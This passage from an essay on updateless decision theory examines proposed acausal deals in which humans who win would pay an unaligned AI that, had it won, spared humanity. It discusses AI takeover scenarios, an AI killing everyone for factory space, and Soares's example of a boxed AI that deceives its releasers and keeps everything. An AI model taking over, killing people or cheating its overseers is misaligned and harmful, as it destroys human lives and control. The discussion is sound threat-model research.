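| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
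| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

You pay twice and then refuse, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times and end up with nothing. In the coin deal with fallbacks of zero, the method has A give the number of units x that maximises √(100 − x) × √x. That number is 50, so A pays in full. In the weekly version A pays in full every week, because new money keeps arriving.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski changes the fallback. He is concerned about an AI that has to learn what humans value. In his example, humans want either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they want rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies. He supposes that whichever they want, they also want it in the other possible universe. An AI that makes rainbows in both averages ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while one that finds out what humans want and makes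 that averages 95. So the updateless AI makes rainbows even when it can see that humans want puppies.

One commenter thought that rainbows were the right answer under those assumptions. Demski replied that the 50 per cent represents our uncertainty about what we value, and that he would rather have a guarantee for whichever hypothesis is true. He therefore sets each hypothesis's fallback to what it would get from an updateful agent, and maximises the product of the gains above those fallbacks. In the example, the AI could no longer ignore the puppy hypothesis completely.

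With this fallback, A doesn't pay in a single coin deal if heads and tails count as separate hypotheses. Under heads, an updateful A gets 10 and an A that pays gets only 7.07, a loss the rule forbids. Repeating the deal with the same coin doesn't change this. But suppose A also has a deal with another agent, C, over 100 units somewhere else that go to C after heads and to A after tails. A then gets 14.14 whichever way the coin lands if everyone pays, compared with 10 if everyone keeps their units, so A pays in both deals.

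The answer also depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If "Earth, with a fair coin" counts as one hypothesis, its fallback is 5 and the even split gives it 7.07, so A pays, again for as long as the deal lasts. Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probabilities to make the result less sensitive to such divisions. But weighting alone doesn't help here, because heads still can't get less than its fallback.

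Lizard World causes trouble even if we don't divide Earth any further. The lizards reward updateful choices, so their world already gets its reward in the fallback and would lose it if A paid. The rule therefore forbids A to pay, although it also stops the lizards from making A do worse on Earth than an updateful agent would. Demski also acknowledges a problem with pairs of hypotheses where whatever one gains, the other loses. If neither may fall below its fallback, neither can gain anything. The product is always zero, so the method no longer favours even changes that would benefit all the other hypotheses.

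### Learning about mathematics but not about coins

A review published under Demski's 2024 post argues instead that an agent should be updateless about physics but should learn about logic. A would then pay forever after an ordinary coin lands heads, but would stop paying over a digit of π once it had calculated the digit.

An advantage of this rule is that A never has a reason to avoid thinking. But A loses deals over mathematical facts as soon as it can work them out, even deals it would have wanted beforehand. It can also be hard to separate mathematical facts from empirical ones. Suppose a computer program chooses who gets the money by running a long calculation on a starting number. The result is a mathematical fact that A can work out if it knows the starting number, but partly an empirical matter if it doesn't. Two agents who knew different things about the program could disagree about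 whether the rule required them to pay.

### Two agents with different starting points

A comment under *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades* (2026) suggests that agents could sign a shared contract that is itself an agent. They might look at their own situations before signing, and the contract would then choose updatelessly for everyone who had signed. A and B might then not need to be updateless themselves. But an updateful A that has already seen heads wouldn't sign, so A and B would still have to sign before they know who will get the money.

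Without a contract, two agents need compatible states of ignorance for as long as their deal lasts. Suppose A would ignore the result of a weekly coin deal for fifty weeks, while B would ignore it for only ten. If A knows this, it should also stop after ten weeks, because B would not have made any payments in return after that.

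## Would humans and an unaligned AI honour a deal across outcomes?

The most concrete arguments about keeping such a deal concern humans and an unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what people want. If humans learn to align AI before they build one that can take over, they keep control of the future and may eventually use the resources of many galaxies. If they fail, an unaligned AI may take control and use those resources for its own aims, the usual example being to make paperclips. It might kill everyone because people and farmland take up room it could use for factories.

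Under the proposed deal, if the AI wins, it leaves humans alive on Earth. If humans win, they spend some of their resources on paperclips, provided that the AI would have spared them if it had won. As in the coin deal, the winner has to give something up when it can no longer gain anything from the deal.

Matolcsi (2024) makes the fullest case for such a deal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The earliest version of the idea he knows of is a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on SL4, an online forum. It later appeared briefly in the book *Superintelligence*. In 2022, Nate Soares, co-author of the paper on functional decision theory, argued in an essay that decision theory gives an unaligned AI no reason to be generous to humans. Matolcsi replied that Soares had refuted only weak versions of the idea. Matolcsi's main proposal relies on simulations, but he considers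 it basically the same as acausal trade.

### Prices and payments

Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left the people on Earth alone, but fewer for each person it killed while taking over. He would still give two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that he approved of and the inhabitants didn't really mind.

The AI might lose more than one planet by sparing humanity. It could probably launch its first spacecraft soonest by turning the whole Earth into a factory, but that would make the planet uninhabitable, so protecting people would delay the launch. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies permanently unreachable. If aliens are also expanding towards us, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one hundred-millionth. He thinks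 enough people care about their friends and families for humanity to offer one ten-millionth in return.

Take rounder figures. Suppose that sparing humanity costs the AI one billionth of its resources, and that victorious humans would pay one millionth of theirs. Both winners would control the same amount, the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, and for now humans pay exactly when the AI would have spared them. If p is the prior probability that humans win, the AI gains ex ante when

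p × 1/1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1/1,000,000,000,

which means that p/(1 − p) must be above 0.001. Humans need only about one chance in a thousand of winning.

| Chance that humans win | AI expects to receive | AI expects to pay | Net, in billionths of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 | +499.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.9 | +99.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | +9.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.999 | +0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.9999 | −0.9 |

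An updateful AI that has won is in the same position as A after heads. Sparing humanity would take a billionth of its resources and gain it nothing, so it refuses.

Matolcsi's own offers are less generous relative to what the AI would give up. Ten planets for one, or a ten-millionth for a hundred-millionth, is a ratio of ten to one, so the AI gains only if humans had more than about a 9 per cent chance of winning. At two planets for one, that chance would have to be more than one in three.

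In 2025 a commenter called Noosphere89 objected that the AI loses more with every constraint placed on it, and that keeping Earth habitable would quickly make the trade a net loss. Whether it would depends on the amounts. If the odds are even and the AI receives one millionth in return, it gains as long as it gives up less than a millionth by sparing people. At Matolcsi's highest figure, that is about a hundred years of delay. The LessWrong user habryka raised a different problem, that somebody might build a rival AI during a year spent protecting people. That risk might be serious for an AI that wasn't yet secure.

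### What humans would be buying

If humans also valued resources in proportion to their quantity, no deal would suit both sides. Humans would keep a billionth of the resources if the AI won and spared them, and would give the AI a millionth if they won. Before learning who won, humans would expect to gain only if their odds of winning, p/(1 − p), were below 0.001, while the AI would expect to gain only if those odds were above 0.001.

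The deal therefore only works if humans care far more about survival than about the last millionth of the universe. Let v be the value of humanity surviving under a victorious AI, as a fraction of the value of winning. Before the outcome is known, humans expect to gain from the deal if (1 − p) × v is greater than p × 1/1,000,000. This means v must be above one millionth at even odds, and above nine millionths if humans are 90 per cent likely to win.

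Matolcsi agrees that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and could fill the extra planets with happy people. He wants it because he also gives weight to the ordinary wish that his friends and their children not be killed. Habryka accepts that the trade could work but doubts he would use his own share of the future for it. He points out that it gives humanity no more in total, because the winners give up planets so that the losers can keep one. The two disagree about values, so they would still disagree if they held the same views on probabilities and updating.

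### Would victorious humans pay?

Humans who win face the same test as the AI. They already control the future, and their friends are alive. If they update on having won, they see that making paperclips would use up a millionth of everything they have and save nobody.

Matolcsi expects to feel this temptation himself. He is afraid now, so giving up a few planets seems obviously worthwhile. A million years after a happy outcome he may no longer feel that way, so he wants to commit himself today. Wei Dai replied that nothing we can do now would bind people so far in the future. He compared such a commitment to a child vowing to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures, then ignoring the vow as an adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth that way. Dai doubted this because he thought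 future people probably wouldn't feel they owed their former selves anything, and future utilitarians could put even a hundred-millionth to good use.

The winners could break the deal because they have learned that they won or because their values have changed, and updatelessness addresses only the first for certain. If they still care about people who would have died under an AI, choosing by their earlier probabilities is enough to make them keep the deal. If they have become total utilitarians, they may no longer want the deal even by those probabilities. Meacham's theory would still make them keep it if it used their initial values, but not if it used their current ones.

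Anthony DiGiovanni asked Dai why he expected his future self to follow UDT if he thought such promises had no force. Dai, who no longer fully endorsed UDT, said that if his future self followed it, he would do so because it seemed right at the time, not because of an old promise. DiGiovanni's own position is close to an updateful agent's. He cares only about the real world, and he sees no independent reason to accept rules of rationality that tie later choices to earlier ones.

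Dai found it puzzling that an earlier self would want to overrule a later self that has the same values and knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni replied that learning more changes a person's incentives, as reaching the cash machine does in Parfit's hitchhiker. Their disagreement is about updating, and better estimates of humanity's chances wouldn't settle it.

Some commenters thought the promise mattered less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that a commitment was unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions. The user Buck would commit only to thinking the argument through later, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous. A third commenter, avturchin, pointed out that a young AI also wouldn't know whether humans would honour the deal. Even if it put the chance at one half, the deal could still be worthwhile. In the example above, the AI would then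 need only a 0.002 chance of human victory, instead of 0.001.

### Can each side tell what the other would do?

Avturchin's estimate is enough only if humans wouldn't also pay an AI that would have killed them. With d again standing for the strength of the link between the two choices, the AI gains ex ante if

p × d × 1/1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1/1,000,000,000.

With even odds, d has to be above one in a thousand.

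Soares argues in much of his 2022 essay that d would be practically zero in a related case. Humans have an AI locked in a box and will release it if they think it will give them half the universe. They inspect its code, don't fully understand it, and decide to take the chance. Long afterwards, the AI can consider whether they would have kept it locked up if it had been going to cheat them. If they were only guessing, they would have released it anyway, so it keeps everything. Soares thinks the AI could become sure enough of this to refuse them even one star system.

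Matolcsi's version is less vulnerable to this argument because humans do the checking after they have won, with help from superintelligent AIs that share their aims. Nobody has to read an unaligned AI's mind before releasing it.

The AI must also predict the humans, and it may have to do so early. Greenblatt, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that sparing people is most burdensome for the AI during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be very good at prediction. If its choice at that stage doesn't depend on what humans would do, victorious humans will know this and have no reason to honour the deal. He thought a well-specified binding commitment by humanity might solve the problem. Two perfect predictors would have no use for such a promise.

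Soares also doubted that people today could claim much credit if somebody else's payment saved them. Matolcsi had argued that our decision to pay if we win is linked to the decisions of luckier humans, and so is partly responsible for saving us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi thought the comparison might fit if a distant civilisation paid, but not if luckier versions of people alive today did, because they would reason much as we do.

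The AI's decision theory matters too. An updateless CDT agent would refuse, as it would in the coin deal. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason roughly this way, so he keeps the simulations. An AI that cares only about its own reward is another difficult case, because paperclips in an outcome where humans won may be worth nothing to it. The title of a February 2026 post that links to Matolcsi's raises the related question of whether reward-seekers will respond to distant incentives.

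### Paying the right AI

If humans win, they also have to work out what the AI that would have beaten them wanted. The commenter quetzal_rainbow argued that there are far too many possibilities. If it takes 100 bits to describe an unaligned AI's aims, there are about 10³⁰ possible AIs, and humans don't have enough planets to give ten to each.

Matolcsi answered that humans could choose one possible AI's aims at random. Suppose a particular AI has a probability q of being the one that emerges if humans fail. If victorious humans choose its aims with the same probability, then what it expects to receive and what it expects to give up are both multiplied by q, so the comparison between them stays the same.

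This works only if humans know roughly how likely each kind of AI was. Soares argued that the survivors' guesses would be spread over many AIs that could never have emerged. Each extra bit of uncertainty halves what a real AI can expect to receive. In the example with even odds, that amount starts out a thousand times as large as what the AI expects to give up, so about ten extra bits would eliminate the margin.

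Matolcsi offered to bet on the point, and Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms. He conceded that the survivors' uncertainty needn't be so large, since they could find a real alien civilisation that was about to build an unaligned AI and use it as their sample. This disagreement was purely about probabilities, and it was one of the few in the discussion on which anyone changed position.

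Matolcsi had assumed the random choice required many real branches, so that each AI would get a partner somewhere. Greenblatt said the argument should work without simulations or a multiverse, as long as the agent is roughly updateless and has a reasonable prior.

### One chance of winning or two?

Soares's main objection is that p may be far smaller than it looks. Someone might give humanity a 20 per cent chance because they don't know whether alignment is easy enough for nearly every Everett branch to succeed or so hard that nearly every branch fails, not because they think humans win in 20 per cent of branches.

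Suppose humans would have needed 75 quantum events to go their way, each with a probability of one half. They survive in one branch out of about 4 × 10²². Soares calculated that the survivors couldn't secure even one star for humans in the other branches by giving up everything they had. In the example, where sparing humanity takes a billionth of a universe, the AI would need at least one branch where humans survive for every billion where they don't, even if the survivors handed over their whole universe.

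Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought that this figure conflicted with Soares's own choice of career. If he works on AI safety, he presumably thinks his work reduces the risk by more than, say, one in ten billion. But whether he was born depended on a few small quantum events several decades ago. A few such events can therefore change the odds by one in ten billion, which is far more than one in 10²². Soares explained that he had meant the figure for people who could already see the takeover happening. He agreed that 75 events might well be enough if they started 50 years ago, but guessed that they wouldn't be if they started now, in a world where humanity was going to fail.

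Greenblatt conceded that trade would be difficult even if humanity survived in one branch in ten billion. With the figures used here, it would be impossible, because the survivors could offer only a tenth of what the AI would give up by sparing humanity.

This dispute about probabilities is partly about updating. An updateful AI that has won will learn that alignment was hard. If it cares about other branches, it will count only the few where humans succeeded anyway. An updateless AI might choose as if it didn't yet know whether alignment is hard. It would then use something like the 20 per cent, which includes the possibility that alignment was easy and humans nearly always won. James Faville, another commenter, argued for this figure on the grounds that agents often have good reason to trade with partners who turn out not to exist.

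The difficulty of alignment depends partly on facts of computer science that could not have been otherwise. An AI that reasons as Faville suggests has to ignore those facts, so the deal is closer to the version in which a digit of π decides who gets the money than to the one with a coin toss. The AI would also have to ignore them just when it was learning enough about minds to take over.

### The smoker and the insurance pool

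Greenblatt suggested a broader deal that includes alien civilisations, so it doesn't rely on luckier versions of humanity. Many of these civilisations may be unsure whether they will keep control of their own AIs. Each could agree to spend at least a thousandth of its resources, if it keeps control, on compensating other civilisations' AIs for sparing their makers. The agreement covers only civilisations that would have honoured it if they had kept control.

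Soares objected that the safer civilisations could think a little longer and find out that they were safe. In his comparison, nobody joins an insurance pool against cancer with a man who has smoked all his life and has a tumour "the size of a grapefruit in his throat". He has to rely on charity. He might tell the others that they would have wanted to join before they checked their own throats, but they can answer that they don't smoke.

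Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten, before he took up smoking. He imagined planets that each put their risk of an AI takeover at 50 per cent but could learn, by thinking for a while, that it was really either 99.99999 or 0.0000001 per cent. All of them would prefer to sign the deal before finding out. Once they know, the safe planets have no selfish reason to sign and the doomed ones have almost nothing to offer. Greenblatt said this was the same problem as a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of π you could look up.

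If the other civilisations are real, the pool is more like the two-region deal than a deal between two possible outcomes, so even an updateful AI could have a reason to spare its makers. The successful civilisations are now in A's position after heads. They know they are safe, so only updatelessness or kindness would give them a reason to contribute.

Soares still expects some successful civilisations to look for places where their own history could have gone wrong, and to pay whoever could have saved them there. He said that he would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker for a similar reason, without needing any earlier commitment. He objects to a civilisation ignoring its own competence, because competence affects nearly all its reasoning, whereas a digit of π has little to do with how well an agent thinks. He compared the pool to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print.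 A civilisation should accept such terms only if they are worth more than the knowledge it gives up, and a competent one could probably find better insurance, for example against a few reckless people of its own.

Faville questioned whether the knowledge was so hard to set aside. He argued that the agent honouring the deal would probably be an aligned AI built by the successful civilisation, and that it could reason very well without considering how competent its makers had been. If he is right, Soares's objection applies more to humans deciding today than to the AI that would eventually act for them. But someone would still have to choose what that AI ignores, which is the problem of picking a prior again.

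The rest of the dispute was about numbers. Greenblatt considered a group of civilisations that all seemed about as competent as ours, and supposed that each had an 85 per cent risk of losing control. He thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9 per cent of them would fail. If one in a thousand succeeded and each gave a thousandth of its resources, every failed civilisation's AI could receive about a millionth of a universe. That is a thousand times what the AI gives up in the example by sparing its makers. If the successful civilisations gave only a millionth each, the AI would receive about as much as it gave up.

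Soares thought the failures might be much more closely correlated than this. If no civilisation like ours can solve alignment, adding more of them to the insurance pool only adds more civilisations that need rescuing. Greenblatt guessed that this kind of insurance had about a 35 per cent chance of mattering on his own view of the risk, and 20 per cent on Soares's, assuming that kindness alone hadn't already achieved most of what the insurance could. Soares thought any rescue was more likely to come from kindness, or from nearby aliens buying stored copies of human minds.

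If correlated failure is the main weakness, civilisations might do better by deliberately trying different things. The title of a May 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's raises the question of whether they should randomise if one survivor can rescue others. Suppose there are two approaches to alignment, exactly one of which works, and nobody can tell which. If every civilisation picks the same approach, there is a 50 per cent chance that all of them fail and nobody is left to honour the deal. If each tosses a coin instead, each still has a 50 per cent chance of failing, but about half of them succeed whichever approach works, and they can save the other half by honouring the deal.
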